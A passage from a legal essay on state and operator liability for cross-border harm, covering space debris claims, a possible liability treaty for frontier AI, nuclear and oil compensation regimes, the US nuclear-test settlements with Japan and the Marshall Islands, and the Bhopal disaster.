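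The Convention still made Canada's case much easier to argue. Under a due diligence standard, Canada would have had to show that the reactor's design or the lack of warning was careless, and the Soviet Union controlled the information about its military satellite. Under the Convention, Canada had to show only the damage and the origin of the debris. It was doubtful whether a search in empty country counted as damage. In 1992 the General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space, which state that compensation includes properly documented search, recovery and clean-up costs. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi considers them very important for interpreting the Convention.

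### Debris since 2024

As of 2008, Canada's claim was the only one any state had made under the Convention. The risk has grown since then. Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」 激化する開発競争が招く野放しの危機* (2026), a Japanese translation of a New York Times report, reports more than 300 rocket launches in 2025, nearly four times as many as ten years earlier. It also cites a study by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American launch regulator, which concluded that by 2035 debris from SpaceX's satellites alone could injure or kill one person every two years.

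The incident that best fits the Convention happened in Kenya. On 30 December 2024, a metal ring about 2.5 metres across and weighing some 500 kilograms crashed into Mukuku village, according to Dawn's *Kenya investigating fallen space debris*. Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Quoted in New York Times Article on Space Debris* (2026) reports that the impact cracked villagers' homes. This is property damage, so the launching state would owe compensation without proof of fault.

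Kenya first had to find out which state was liable. *The possible reentry in Kenya on 2024 Dec 30* compared reports of the fallen ring with objects known to be in orbit. One candidate seemed too light, and another, an American rocket stage, had reportedly come down at a different time and place. Xataka On's *A Half-Ton Metal Ring Fell From the Sky in Kenya* recounts that a Kenyan newspaper reported the government had demanded compensation from India, which Kenya's space agency said was false. Months later, officials established that the ring came from a French rocket that had launched an American broadcasting satellite, and that the ring had been in orbit for more than 16 years. The villagers depend on their government to claim against France, and the government may not think a few cracked houses are worth a diplomatic dispute.

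In 2024, debris from the International Space Station went through the roof and two floors of a family's home in Florida. The space treaties give victims no direct international claim against the companies involved (Brown, 2026, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*). The Convention also excludes claims by the launching state's own nationals, so an American family could not have used it against the United States.

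Debris from Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX launches from Texas, has reached a turtle-nesting beach in Mexico. YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026) reports that Mexico may seek to have the launch site moved, which would be a demand for prevention. A claim for compensation would raise the question Canada faced of whether polluted land counts as damaged property. Press reports do not make clear whether any state has formally invoked the Convention over the incidents since 2024.

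Evidence may be hard to obtain even when the launcher is known. After a Starship exploded over the Caribbean in 2025, SpaceX used holidaymakers' videos to help track the debris. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration refused to release information indicating where the debris fell.

States are now liable for damage caused by a largely commercial industry, and some want operators to reimburse them. Teige's *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (2026) describes a bill that Estonia's cabinet backed in November 2026. The bill would normally require €60 million of insurance per incident and would let the state recover an entire international compensation payment from the satellite operator, even if the operator was not at fault. Lulu Makapela, in the collection by Bratu and colleagues, warns that such insurance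 can keep newcomers from developing countries out of the industry, but that without it their governments may face debts they cannot afford.

### AI aboard spacecraft

Some legal writing on AI and the Liability Convention concerns software that steers satellites or avoids collisions. The Convention already applies in these cases because the software is part of a space object. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, sees two possible injustices. A state might escape liability for a collision in orbit by arguing that the system acted autonomously and that the state breached no standard of care. Or a state might have to pay for damage caused by a foreign company's autonomous satellite merely because it provided the launch site. Li proposes widening the definition of launching state, reconsidering absolute liability, and writing standards of care for AI systems.

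The first problem concerns only fault liability. Li quotes an earlier article by Bratu and two co-authors, who saw no particular difficulty with damage on the ground, where the state pays however autonomous the object was. Under absolute liability, the claimant does not have to show what a careful designer would have foreseen.

### Would the same rule work for AI in general?

That advantage would also matter for AI on the ground, since outsiders can rarely judge how carefully a developer trained and tested a model. But the Convention covers a model only if it is part of a space object. Extending its rule to frontier AI would require a new treaty, and the drafters would have to find equivalents for the Convention's main terms.

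A space launch is a single, dated event that exposes people abroad to danger. In AI, releasing a model is a closer counterpart to a launch than training one. Governments can observe training more easily, because it takes place in large data centres, but a model that stays on its developer's computers may expose nobody abroad. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall the copies, just as it could not recall a rocket after launch. If it instead sells access to a model on its own servers, it can still alter or withdraw the model, and the activity is more like running a plant. A treaty that covered only release would not cover harm from a model that attacked outside systems during testing. The Liability Convention deals with a similar problem by including attempted launches, and an AI treaty could include testing in the same way.

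For AI, the equivalent of the launching state could be the state where the developer trained the model, the state that hosts the servers, the developer's home state, or a state that commissioned the work. Under joint and several liability, the affected state would not have to identify the right one. But a claimant could also recover everything from a country that merely hosted a data centre, and Li finds the same unfairness in the case of the launch site. AI adds the difficulty that third parties can modify a published model after release. Third parties do not rebuild satellites in orbit and bring them down on other countries, so the Convention has no rule for dividing responsibility with them.

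A registry would be easy to design for the largest AI models. States could record each model's developer and release date, and the state of registry could be liable first. But a registry helps a victim only if the harm can be matched to an entry. One of the Cosmos fragments had Cyrillic lettering, and the Soviet Union admitted the debris was its own. The ring in Kenya took months to identify, even though it weighed half a ton and came from an industry that tracks and registers what it launches. A fraudulent message or malicious code may carry no sign of which model produced it, so tracing the cause of harm is probably the weakest point of the analogy with space objects.

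People under a falling satellite have done nothing to bring it down, whereas people in a state harmed by an AI system may have used the system to cause the harm. If a local criminal used a foreign model to rob local pensioners, a defence like the Convention's would defeat much of the claim, because the state would be representing a population that included the wrongdoer. The analogy with falling satellites is better for bystanders, such as hospital patients when an AI system in another country disables the hospital's computers.

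Much of the harm people fear from AI would fall outside the Convention's definition of damage. Deaths in that hospital would count, but lost jobs and manipulated elections would not, and it is doubtful that financial loss without property damage would. A wider definition would cover more of the harm but make governments less willing to sign.

Article VI may be the easiest part of the Outer Space Treaty to adapt for frontier AI. It allowed private companies into space on condition that a state authorised them, supervised them and took responsibility for what they did. A treaty on frontier AI could set the same condition. Treaties on nuclear power instead make the operator the first to pay. The space powers of the 1960s accepted the Article VI condition when the industry hardly existed and they expected damage to be rare. The states that host frontier AI developers would be accepting it for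 large existing companies, with no comparable reason to expect their liability to be small.

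## Making the operator pay, with the state behind it

Outside space law, states have mostly avoided promising to pay for accidents. Their treaties on nuclear power, oil tankers and several other dangerous activities make one party, usually the operator, strictly liable. The treaties generally cap what that party owes and require it to carry insurance, and they often add a fund for losses above the cap. The source state regulates the activity and, under some treaties, contributes money.

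The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) explains the reasoning behind this model. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, because that would be hard in a complex plant whose workings the industry keeps secret. In exchange, the operator's liability is capped, which makes the risk easier to insure. Naming a single defendant tells victims whom to sue. But the Commission accepted that a low cap could become "a licence to pollute".

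### A reactor accident and an oil spill

A group of mostly western European states uses the Paris Convention on nuclear liability together with the Brussels Supplementary Convention. The current versions took effect in 2022 and provide money in three tiers:

1. The operator is liable for at least €700 million and must hold insurance or other security for it. If that security is missing or falls short, the state where the reactor stands must make up the difference.
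2. The same state then pays from public funds until the total reaches €1.2 billion.
3. All the member states together contribute up to another €300 million, in shares that depend on the size of their economies and their reactor capacity.

Suppose an accident causes €2 billion of damage and the operator's liability stops at the minimum. The three tiers provide €1.5 billion, so if the victims share it in proportion to their losses, each recovers 75 cents per euro lost. The source state pays €500 million under the second tier even if it regulated the reactor perfectly. It is therefore liable without wrongdoing, but it knows in advance the most it can owe under that tier. The Vienna Convention, which is open to states worldwide, sets a lower minimum for operator liability. Its 1997 revision generally requires 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth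 somewhat more than a US dollar.

A ship's owner is liable for oil spills, even if a charterer is operating the ship. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, governments raised the owner's maximum liability to 89.77 million SDR and the total compensation available, including from an international fund, to 203 million. States can also join a supplementary fund that raises the total to 750 million. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for both funds, whereas taxpayers pay for the upper tiers of nuclear compensation.

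### What Chernobyl's neighbours received

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign victims had no claim under either. Membership might not have helped much, because the original Vienna Convention let a state cap its operator's liability at as little as 5 million dollars, measured by the dollar's 1963 value in gold.

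Several European governments compensated their own people. According to the international lawyer Philippe Sands, whom the International Law Commission cites, they reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union but never made formal claims. Western European governments, whose countries would probably be harmed by another accident, later paid for safety work on eastern European reactors.

The states affected by Chernobyl could plausibly have argued that the Soviet Union was liable under the law of state responsibility. The Soviet state ran the reactor itself, and it announced the accident two days later, only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. But no court had automatic jurisdiction over the Soviet Union. Some of the affected states also had reactors of their own and may not have wanted to set a precedent.

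Victims of another accident that year did better. On 1 November 1986, firefighting water from a fire at the Sandoz chemical company in Switzerland washed pollution into the Rhine. The company settled more than 1,000 claims from downstream for 36 million German marks, most of which went to states. The Rhine states could claim from a solvent company, whereas Chernobyl's operator was the Soviet state.

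### From the state's debt to the operator's

The International Law Commission started from the principle that "an innocent victim should not be left to bear loss or injury", as Robert Quentin-Baxter wrote in 1982 while leading its work on the subject. Later drafts kept a version of that principle but changed who should pay.

The International Law Commission's 1996 draft still focused largely on the source state. It said that liability "arises from significant transboundary harm" but did not specify whose liability. It required the two states to negotiate, considering the source state's care and profit, whether the affected state shared in the benefits, the affected state's safety standards, and what victims could already recover in court. If consultations before an activity failed, the source state could go ahead "at its own risk". The draft also included, in brackets, activities that carried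 no recognised risk but caused harm.

The International Law Commission then separated prevention from liability and finished the prevention articles first. In 2001 the General Assembly asked it to return to liability, and in 2006 it produced a text that makes the operator primarily liable. The Commission explained that, under existing treaties, state liability was accepted "essentially in the case of outer space activities". The 2006 commentary mentions the old duty to negotiate only in a footnote. The Commission also decided that it did not need to fix the state's share of the loss, or even define the state's role precisely.

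### The eight principles

Principle 1 of the *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (Centre for International Law, 2006) limits their scope to cross-border damage from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit. The Commission assumed that the source state had met its duty of prevention, so the principles deal only with harm that occurs even when the state has met that duty.

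Principle 2 defines damage as significant harm to people, property or the environment, including cultural heritage. It also counts the reasonable cost of restoring the environment and of responding to the accident. Under that definition, Canada could have claimed the cost of its search for the Cosmos 954 debris without arguing that polluted land was damaged property. The aims stated in Principle 3 are prompt and adequate compensation and protection of the environment for its own sake.

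Principle 4 tells the source state how to organise payment. In effect it sets out an order:

1. The operator, or another suitable party, is liable without proof of fault.
2. That party must hold insurance, a bond or some other financial guarantee to cover claims.
3. In appropriate cases, the industry must set up a national fund.
4. If these sources do not provide adequate compensation, the source state should "ensure that additional financial resources are made available".

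This order would have helped the families in case (c), the gas leak in which everyone took due care. Suppose the law caps the company's liability at 30 million dollars, its insurer pays that sum, and an industry fund adds 10 million. The loss was 50 million, so the source state should ensure that the last 10 million is available. It could use its own budget or tax the industry's customers. If the state ran the plant itself, it would be the operator and would pay first.

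The source state could also reply that 40 million was enough. The International Law Commission wrote that the state is "not necessarily obliged" to pay compensation itself, and that compensation can be adequate without being full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. Principle 4 therefore recommends that victims receive compensation, but it does not guarantee them the full amount.

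Under principle 5, the source state must promptly notify every state that an accident has affected or may affect, and must ensure a proper response based on the best available science and technology. Affected states must do what they can to limit the damage. The International Court of Justice has indicated that a state may lose compensation for losses it could have avoided. Principle 5 uses "shall" instead of the "should" of principle 4, perhaps because the Corfu Channel judgment already supported the duty to warn.

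Under principle 6, foreign victims must have access to remedies in the source state that are at least as prompt, adequate and effective as those its own residents have. A farmer could sue the operator directly, without waiting for a government to take up the claim. A 1974 treaty between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden already gave people across the border equal access to courts and agencies. But equal treatment helps little if the source state's own residents have poor remedies. The Commission acknowledged less agreement on what the remedies must provide. Litigation can also be slow. The claims over the *Amoco Cadiz*, a supertanker that spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years.

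Under Principle 7, states should conclude treaties for particular industries or regions, with industry or state funds to cover what the operator cannot pay. Under Principle 8, they should pass the necessary national laws and apply them without discrimination.

The International Law Commission chose non-binding principles partly because they would not require states to harmonise their laws, and partly because it thought more governments would accept them. It did not try to establish which parts were already customary law. Because the principles are not binding, a state does not owe compensation merely for ignoring principle 4, although a court might find that custom supports some element of the text. The principles also leave out the global commons, such as the high seas, which the Commission thought needed separate treatment. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of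 international lawyers, has since adopted a resolution on the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

### Harm through "physical consequences"

An activity has to pass four tests before the principles apply:

1. International law does not prohibit it.
2. It involves a risk of significant harm.
3. The harm crosses a border.
4. The activity causes the harm through its physical consequences.

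The second test depends on whether a properly informed observer would have recognised the risk, whatever the operator believed. The International Law Commission's 1996 commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Keeping it in use is then a hazardous activity, even though building it was not. A harm that no informed observer could have foreseen would fail the test.

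The fourth test excludes the most. The Commission used it to rule out harm from trade, monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, which can seriously harm people abroad without any physical accident. Four cases show how the test applies and where its application is uncertain.

A lawful chemical plant leaks toxic gas that kills people across the border. This case passes all four tests if an informed observer would have recognised the danger.

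If a central bank abruptly raised interest rates and share prices collapsed in a neighbouring country, the losses would not be covered, because the commentary expressly excludes monetary policy. If a private trading firm's faulty software caused the crash, the exclusion for government policy would not apply. But the losses would still have spread through prices, so this case would most likely also fail the physical test.

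If thieves copy the medical records of a million foreigners from a company with poor security, the patients may suffer fraud or humiliation, but the copying itself injures nobody and damages no equipment. Such a theft probably fails the fourth test. It also fits the definition of damage poorly, because the definition covers financial loss mainly when it follows from injury or property damage. For other loss of income caused directly by an accident, the Commission said only that one could reasonably expect "efforts" to compensate the victim.

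If a cyberattack from abroad shuts down a hospital's equipment and patients die, the harm is certainly physical. On a narrow reading, the activity must also reach its victims physically, as gas or floodwater does, and code would not qualify. On a broader reading, the activity need only result in bodily injury. The broader reading seems better, because the Commission's stated purpose was to exclude economic and social policy, and hospital deaths are a very different kind of harm. But the commentary does not discuss software, and a source state could reasonably defend the narrow reading.

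Even on the broader reading, the patients' families may have nobody to claim from. If a state carried out the attack, it probably broke international law, and the claim falls under the law of state responsibility. If criminals did it with a tool that a company had lawfully developed, the families might argue that developing the tool was the hazardous activity. But the operator would then probably be the criminals, who controlled the tool at the time of the incident. Strict liability treaties also commonly release the operator when a third party's deliberate wrongdoing was the sole cause of the damage. The company might escape liability on either ground, and the criminals are unlikely to be insured.

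### What governments have done with the text

The General Assembly took note of the principles in December 2006 and annexed them to resolution 61/36. Governments disagreed about the source state's role from the beginning, according to a summary of their debate that the UN secretariat gave the International Law Commission (2007). Some wanted the source state to do more when the operator could not pay, or when the state had failed to prevent damage from an activity it had authorised. Others preferred the weaker duty because the activities were lawful. One view was that hazardous industries often move to developing countries, so the company's home state, and other states that benefit, should provide the extra money. Another was that states could not realistically make insurance available to every hazardous enterprise.

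They also disagreed about the legal form. Some delegations wanted a treaty, while others thought the principles too aspirational for one and warned against passing "a convention in disguise". The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, a summary of the 2019 debate, records that governments were still divided, with some wanting to keep the articles and principles as they were and others seeing merit in a single convention covering both. Challenger (2022), in *AOSIS Sixth Committee Statement on Transboundary Harm*, told the Assembly's legal committee on behalf of 39 small island states that governments had still not decided to draft a convention.

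The UN General Assembly adopted its latest resolution on the subject without a vote in December 2022. The draft from its legal committee commended the principles to governments "once again". Governments can keep commending the text because doing so does not bind them. The draft also invited more comments and scheduled the next debate for the eighty-second session, which begins in 2027. The Assembly had previously returned to the subject every three years.

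### Was the Commission right to retreat?

The Commission had good reasons to make the operator pay first. The operator has the most control over the danger and usually earns the direct profit. Having to pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent them and makes the price of its product reflect their cost, whereas taxpayers subsidise the company if the state pays. Victims can also sue an insured company without proving that a foreign inspectorate was careless. After the resistance to Barboza's proposals, a text that made states strictly liable for every dangerous industry would also have had little chance of acceptance.

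The legal support for the model was weaker than the commentary's long list of treaties suggests. The International Law Commission's recent examples of strict liability were the Lugano Convention of 1993 on dangerous activities, the Basel Protocol of 1999 on hazardous waste and the Kiev Protocol of 2003 on industrial accidents affecting shared waters. None was in force in 2006. The Commission also relied on the polluter-pays principle, but acknowledged that an arbitral tribunal had decided in 2004, in a dispute between France and the Netherlands over salt in the Rhine, that this principle was not part of general international law. States had been more willing to negotiate treaties on operator liability than to accept them, except in a few industries such as oil and nuclear power.

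The more serious criticism is that the last step of principle 4 requires least of the source state when victims need it most, after the operator has gone bankrupt and the insurance and industry fund have run out. It sets no sum or deadline and gives nobody a right to enforce it. Some governments defended this on the ground that the activity was lawful. That explains why the state has done no wrong, but not why people abroad should bear the loss from an activity the state chose to authorise.

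Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which covers nuclear accidents, states accept a fixed second tier of payment from public funds, even when they are not at fault. The Commission could have recommended the same for other industries, with each treaty setting the amounts. This would have been a middle course between unlimited state liability and a vague recommendation. The operator would still have paid first, and victims would have known what the source state owed them when the operator's money ran out.

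## Payment without admitting liability after United States nuclear tests

An ex gratia payment is money that a state gives to victims without admitting any legal duty to pay. The treaties on civil nuclear accidents fix the source state's share in advance, but none of them covered weapons tests, so the United States had to decide what to pay after its Pacific tests had done harm. It settled with Japanese fishermen and the people of the Marshall Islands. The Soviet Union later paid Canada for Cosmos 954, also without admitting liability.

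A government that pays without admitting liability may privately accept that it has a duty to pay, may be acting out of charity, or may want to end the claims. The American case is unusually good evidence because the memoranda in which officials discussed their reasons are now public.

### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. Its yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test. Fallout spread over several inhabited atolls and over *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the danger zone the United States had announced. White ash fell on the 23 crew members for hours, and they had radiation sickness when they reached port two weeks later. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Doctors have disputed whether he died from radiation or from hepatitis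 caused by blood transfusions during his treatment.

The American government has called the exposure an accident, caused by an unexpectedly large explosion and a sudden change of wind. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives reasons to doubt this. The United States also maintains that the yield was "not a total surprise", and its officials knew before the test that the winds were changing. A study for an American defence agency concluded that the wind shift did not contribute significantly to the fallout on three of the atolls. A court applying the due diligence standard would have had to examine this evidence, but the settlement with Japan made that unnecessary.

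### How the two governments reached two million dollars

The American embassy in Tokyo first suggested $150,000. Japan put its losses at slightly over $7 million, according to *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, a memorandum to the Secretary of State (Drumright, 1954). Only about $800,000 of this was direct damage. The rest was lost profits, depressed fish prices and government spending. A court might have rejected some of these losses as too indirect, as the Trail Smelter tribunal did with the shopkeepers' losses. Ambassador John Allison considered the problem mainly political and wanted authority to offer between $500,000 and $1 million.

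By the autumn that was no longer enough. Japan's foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, told American officials that Kuboyama's death had changed the situation and that people still had to throw away radioactive tuna. Okazaki thought $2 million would certainly satisfy the Japanese public and hoped to settle before testing resumed. *Bikini Compensation*, McClurkin's record of the meeting, reports that Walter Robertson, the senior American present, replied that the United States wanted to be fair but did not want to set unfortunate "precedents". Both men preferred a single final settlement. Robertson mentioned a legal inquiry as a possible alternative but hoped to avoid it.

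The two sides also argued about the wording of the note. Allison (1954) reported by telegram that a Japanese official said informally in December that the Foreign Office considered the United States legally liable but did not wish to press the point. The official asked the Americans to delete the phrase describing the payment as an "act of grace" made without reference to legal liability. An embassy officer answered that the phrase was the essential point of the note and was unlikely to be removed.

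In an exchange of notes on 4 January 1955, the United States offered Japan $2 million "ex gratia" and "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan accepted the money in full settlement of all claims against the United States and its nationals for injuries and losses from the 1954 tests. The Japanese cabinet set aside three-quarters of it for the tuna industry. The port city and the hospitals that had treated the men received $108,000, and the boat's owner and crew shared $151,000. The crew members received about $5,500 each on average, which together came to about 6 per cent of the total.

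The United States clearly wanted to end the claims without setting a precedent, and to keep good relations with an ally while it went on testing. Charity had little to do with the payment. Officials proposed to take the money from the foreign security budget, and the State Department drafted a finding that the payment was "important to the security of the United States". Robertson (1954), in *Bikini Compensation*, urged quick approval because Japan's new minority government faced elections and was unlikely to accept less. Robertson also called the sum a "reparations figure", which might suggest that some officials thought they owed it, though one loosely used word is weak evidence. The payment secured a release from the claims, but it did not require anyone in Japan to stop talking about the tests.

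That release covered people who had received little or nothing for their own injuries. Hundreds of other Japanese boats had caught contaminated fish that year, but the health ministry disclosed records of their crews' exposure only in 2014. In 2016, former crew members and bereaved relatives sued the Japanese government in Kochi, a fishing prefecture, arguing that it had concealed the records and deprived them of the chance to seek compensation. They lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2019. Diplomatic protection lets a government give up its citizens' claims even before they know they have them, and in a 2020 suit crew members argued that Japan itself should compensate them because its settlement had given up their claims against the United States.

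### A test site under American trusteeship

The United States conducted 67 known nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Their combined yield was about 108 megatons, which the UN human rights office equates to exploding one Hiroshima-sized bomb a day for nearly 20 years. All but the first two tests took place while the United States governed the islands as a United Nations trust territory.

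The harm to the islanders was therefore not plainly transboundary. The United States was the source state because it controlled the activity, but there was no separate affected state to bring a claim, and most legal rules on harm between neighbouring states assume two governments. However, the United States had duties as trustee that a neighbouring state would not have had. The trusteeship terms required it to protect the islanders' health and rights, so their moral claim was, if anything, stronger than that of the Japanese fishermen.

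In May 1954 the islanders asked the UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised trust territories, to have the tests stopped or at least made as safe as possible. The United States carried out another test the following week. Its representative then assured the Council that everyone exposed had recovered, and the Council recommended precautions if testing had to continue. After a second petition in 1956 the Council reaffirmed that position, and the United States conducted 49 more tests.

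Some of the harm came from official decisions after the explosions. American authorities took two to three days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, and never evacuated Ailuk because they judged the effort too great for the health risk. They declared Rongelap safe in 1957, but those who had returned asked to leave in 1985 because they feared lingering radiation. Some of the people of Bikini went home after a similar announcement in 1968. Ten years later they had to leave again because measurements showed rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies.

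### The section 177 settlement

The Marshall Islands' new government negotiated its settlement while the islands were still under American trusteeship. In section 177 of the Compact of Free Association, the treaty that governs relations between the two countries, the United States "accepts the responsibility for compensation" due to Marshallese citizens for the harm that the tests did to them and their property. The United States went much further here than it had with Japan, and because it accepted responsibility, "ex gratia" poorly describes the money due under the settlement. The details are in a separate agreement that the two governments signed in 1983 and brought into force with the Compact in October 1986.

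Its main terms were these:

1. The United States put $150 million into a fund. As the Justice Department's *John v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, explains, the fund was to be professionally invested, and its income and, if necessary, its capital were to pay for compensation and other purposes.
2. The Marshall Islands set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide individual claims and pay its awards out of the fund.
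3. The agreement settled "all claims, past, present and future", and barred the islanders from pursuing the United States or its contractors and citizens over the tests.
4. Under a "changed circumstances" clause, the Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more money if loss or injury came to light later. The injuries had to be ones that nobody could reasonably have identified when the agreement took effect, and they had to make its terms "manifestly inadequate".

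The waiver took effect before the Tribunal had assessed any claims. The agreement capped what the United States would have to pay under it, so the victims bore the risk that the harm would turn out to be greater. They were also poorly placed to judge that risk, because the United States knew more about the damage than they did. Narita and Abe (2026), in *Addressing Nuclear Legacy in the Marshall Islands*, observe that many of the arrangements with the United States were negotiated under "profound information asymmetry" about health and contamination.

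### What the Tribunal awarded and what it could pay

The Tribunal, set up in 1987, assessed more than $2.3 billion in claims. The original $150 million would have covered only about 6.5% of that, even if all of it had gone to these awards. The Tribunal paid claimants in instalments, in proportion to their awards, until its money ran out in mid-2009. BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands* cites the Marshallese nuclear commission's figures for what was still owed. Personal injury claimants together recovered about three-quarters of their awards, while owners of contaminated land recovered almost nothing.

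| Claim | Estimated or awarded | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's losses from the 1954 tests | Just over $7 million (Japan's estimate) | $2 million | About $5 million, given up in the settlement |
| Marshall Islands, personal injury | Over $91 million | About $70 million | Over $23 million |
| Marshall Islands, property damage | About $2.3 billion | A small fraction | About $2.2 billion |

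The American government estimates that it has provided $850 million to affected communities, including money from before the Compact. An earlier estimate, in the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, was between $520 million and $550 million, about half of it in ex gratia payments by Congress. These totals show that the United States provided much more than a single payment. However, they cannot simply be subtracted from the Tribunal's awards, because they include spending on health care, radiation monitoring, clean-up and resettlement, and a service such as a medical survey does not compensate families for land they cannot use.

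The property figure also depends partly on how clean the land has to be. The US Department of Energy applies a limit of 100 millirem of radiation a year in the islands, while the Marshallese nuclear commission wants the 15 millirem that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses. The EPA replies that it recommends 15 only until a clean-up is finished, and 100 after that. The stricter limit raises the bill because more soil needs treatment, but even a much smaller bill would have exhausted the fund.

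### Attempts to reopen the settlement

The islanders had gone to the American courts before the settlement took effect. In *Juda v. United States*, a decision in one group of these cases, Judge Harkins counted fourteen petitions filed in 1981 and 1982 for about 5,000 people. The court dismissed these claims in 1987 because the settlement had removed its power to hear them. The people of Bikini sued again after the Tribunal failed to pay their award. A federal appeals court dismissed that case on the same ground in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. No court found in these rulings that the United States had paid enough.

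In September 2000 the Marshall Islands turned to its remaining option, a petition under the changed-circumstances clause. The petition, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Petitions and Memorials* (2000), relied on newly declassified information and advances in science. Four years later a working group convened by the State Department concluded that it did not meet the clause's criteria. Congress held hearings in 2005 but has never acted on the petition.

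The clause was a weak protection for two reasons. The Marshall Islands has to show injuries that came to light later, so a shortage of money in the fund is not enough. And even if a petition meets every condition, Congress can decline to pay, which leaves the United States to decide whether it owes more. An independent arbitrator with power to order a further payment would have made the protection much stronger, but also made the settlement more expensive for the United States.

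The two governments renewed the Compact's economic terms in an agreement signed in 2023 and in force since 1 May 2024. Under it, the United States promised the Marshall Islands about $2.3 billion over 20 years. The money is for general assistance in a relationship that also gives the United States military access, though the amount happens to be similar to the Tribunal's awards. The new terms leave the 1983 settlement unchanged and are not presented as reparations. They include $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make documents about the tests easier to use, and the United States may attach conditions to both.

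OHCHR argues that the settlement does not necessarily rule out further remedies, because the United States governed the Marshall Islands when it was made and controlled much of the relevant information. The office relies on the International Court of Justice's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, in which the court doubted that a colony's consent to losing part of its territory could count as an international agreement. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but the Marshallese approved the Compact in a plebiscite, and their independent government has since renewed parts of it without changing the nuclear settlement. No court has applied the Chagos reasoning to a waiver of compensation, and the United States has not consented to a forum that could.

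The dispute returned to the UN Human Rights Council in October 2026. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports the UN office's finding that no claimant has received full compensation, and that the settlement left out moral damage, environmental degradation and harm to future generations. The United States, which had left the Council the year before, did not take part. A UN official said the continued denial of a remedy was itself a human rights violation. The Council's resolution, adopted by consensus on 7 October, was more modest. PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that it asks for continued UN technical assistance to the islands.

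Delay makes the claims harder to prove. Narita and Abe point out that the survivors with documented exposure are dying while the number of descendants who may be affected grows. Claims increasingly depend on probabilities rather than a known dose, and it becomes less clear whether to compensate individuals or whole communities.

### Whether such payments make law

If states regularly pay for harm from dangerous activities, the practice might in time create a legal duty to pay. Customary law needs both a general practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. Ex gratia payments provide some of the practice, but it is doubtful that they can establish the belief.

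The argument for treating these payments as evidence of a legal duty is that a government's conduct matters more than its disclaimers. A government that pays after every serious accident acts as though it has an obligation, even if it describes each payment as a favour. Other governments may come to expect payment even when the payer denies liability. In 1954, Japan's Foreign Office thought the United States was legally liable, and a claimant can reasonably ask why the payer's description of the money should prevail over the recipient's.

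The case against treating these payments as evidence of a customary duty to compensate is stronger. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a practice becomes custom only if states follow it from a sense of legal duty, so even frequent acts done out of courtesy or convenience are not enough. In its notes to Japan, the United States expressly set legal liability aside, and Robertson's remark about precedents shows that this was deliberate. Japan privately held the opposite view but signed the note anyway. The acceptance of responsibility in section 177 is better evidence of a duty, but it is one term of a negotiated treaty with a territory the United States had governed, so it is weak evidence of what states without such a relationship owe each other.

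Letting states pay without admitting liability also has a practical benefit. Japan reached a settlement with the United States within a year of the Castle Bravo test. If every such payment counted as an admission, a cautious government would offer nothing until a court ordered it to pay, and in most disputes between states no court can order payment.

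## Bhopal and the duties of a company's home state

The gas that escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in December 1984 never left India. An Indian company ran the plant, Indian agencies licensed and inspected it, and the victims were Indian. India was both the source state and the affected state, so the rules on cross-border harm did not appear to apply. But an American company, Union Carbide Corporation, owned 50.9 per cent of the operator and had supplied the plant's basic design. The United States was involved only as the parent company's home state, and it could have owed the victims anything only if states have duties concerning what their companies do abroad.

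### The leak and the number of victims

*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) describes how several safety systems failed at once. Water got into a tank holding about forty tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic pesticide ingredient, and the reaction built up heat and pressure until a safety valve gave way. The refrigeration unit that should have cooled the tank had no coolant. Three weeks earlier, staff had switched off the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas, and the flare system had been out of service for three months.

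Nobody knows how many people died, and the estimates cover different periods. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York cited estimates of up to 2,100 in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986). India's Supreme Court assumed about 3,000 in 1989, and by 2010 the Indian government had counted 5,295. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives at least 5,479. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at 3,800, but reports estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) attributes more than 22,000 deaths to exposure, and *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* cites up to 30,000.

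The number of injured also rose, from the 102,000 assumed in 1989 to an official total of about 568,000. The authorities classed most of the additional injuries as minor. Broughton thinks health studies understate the harm because many people left the city after the leak and researchers lost track of them.

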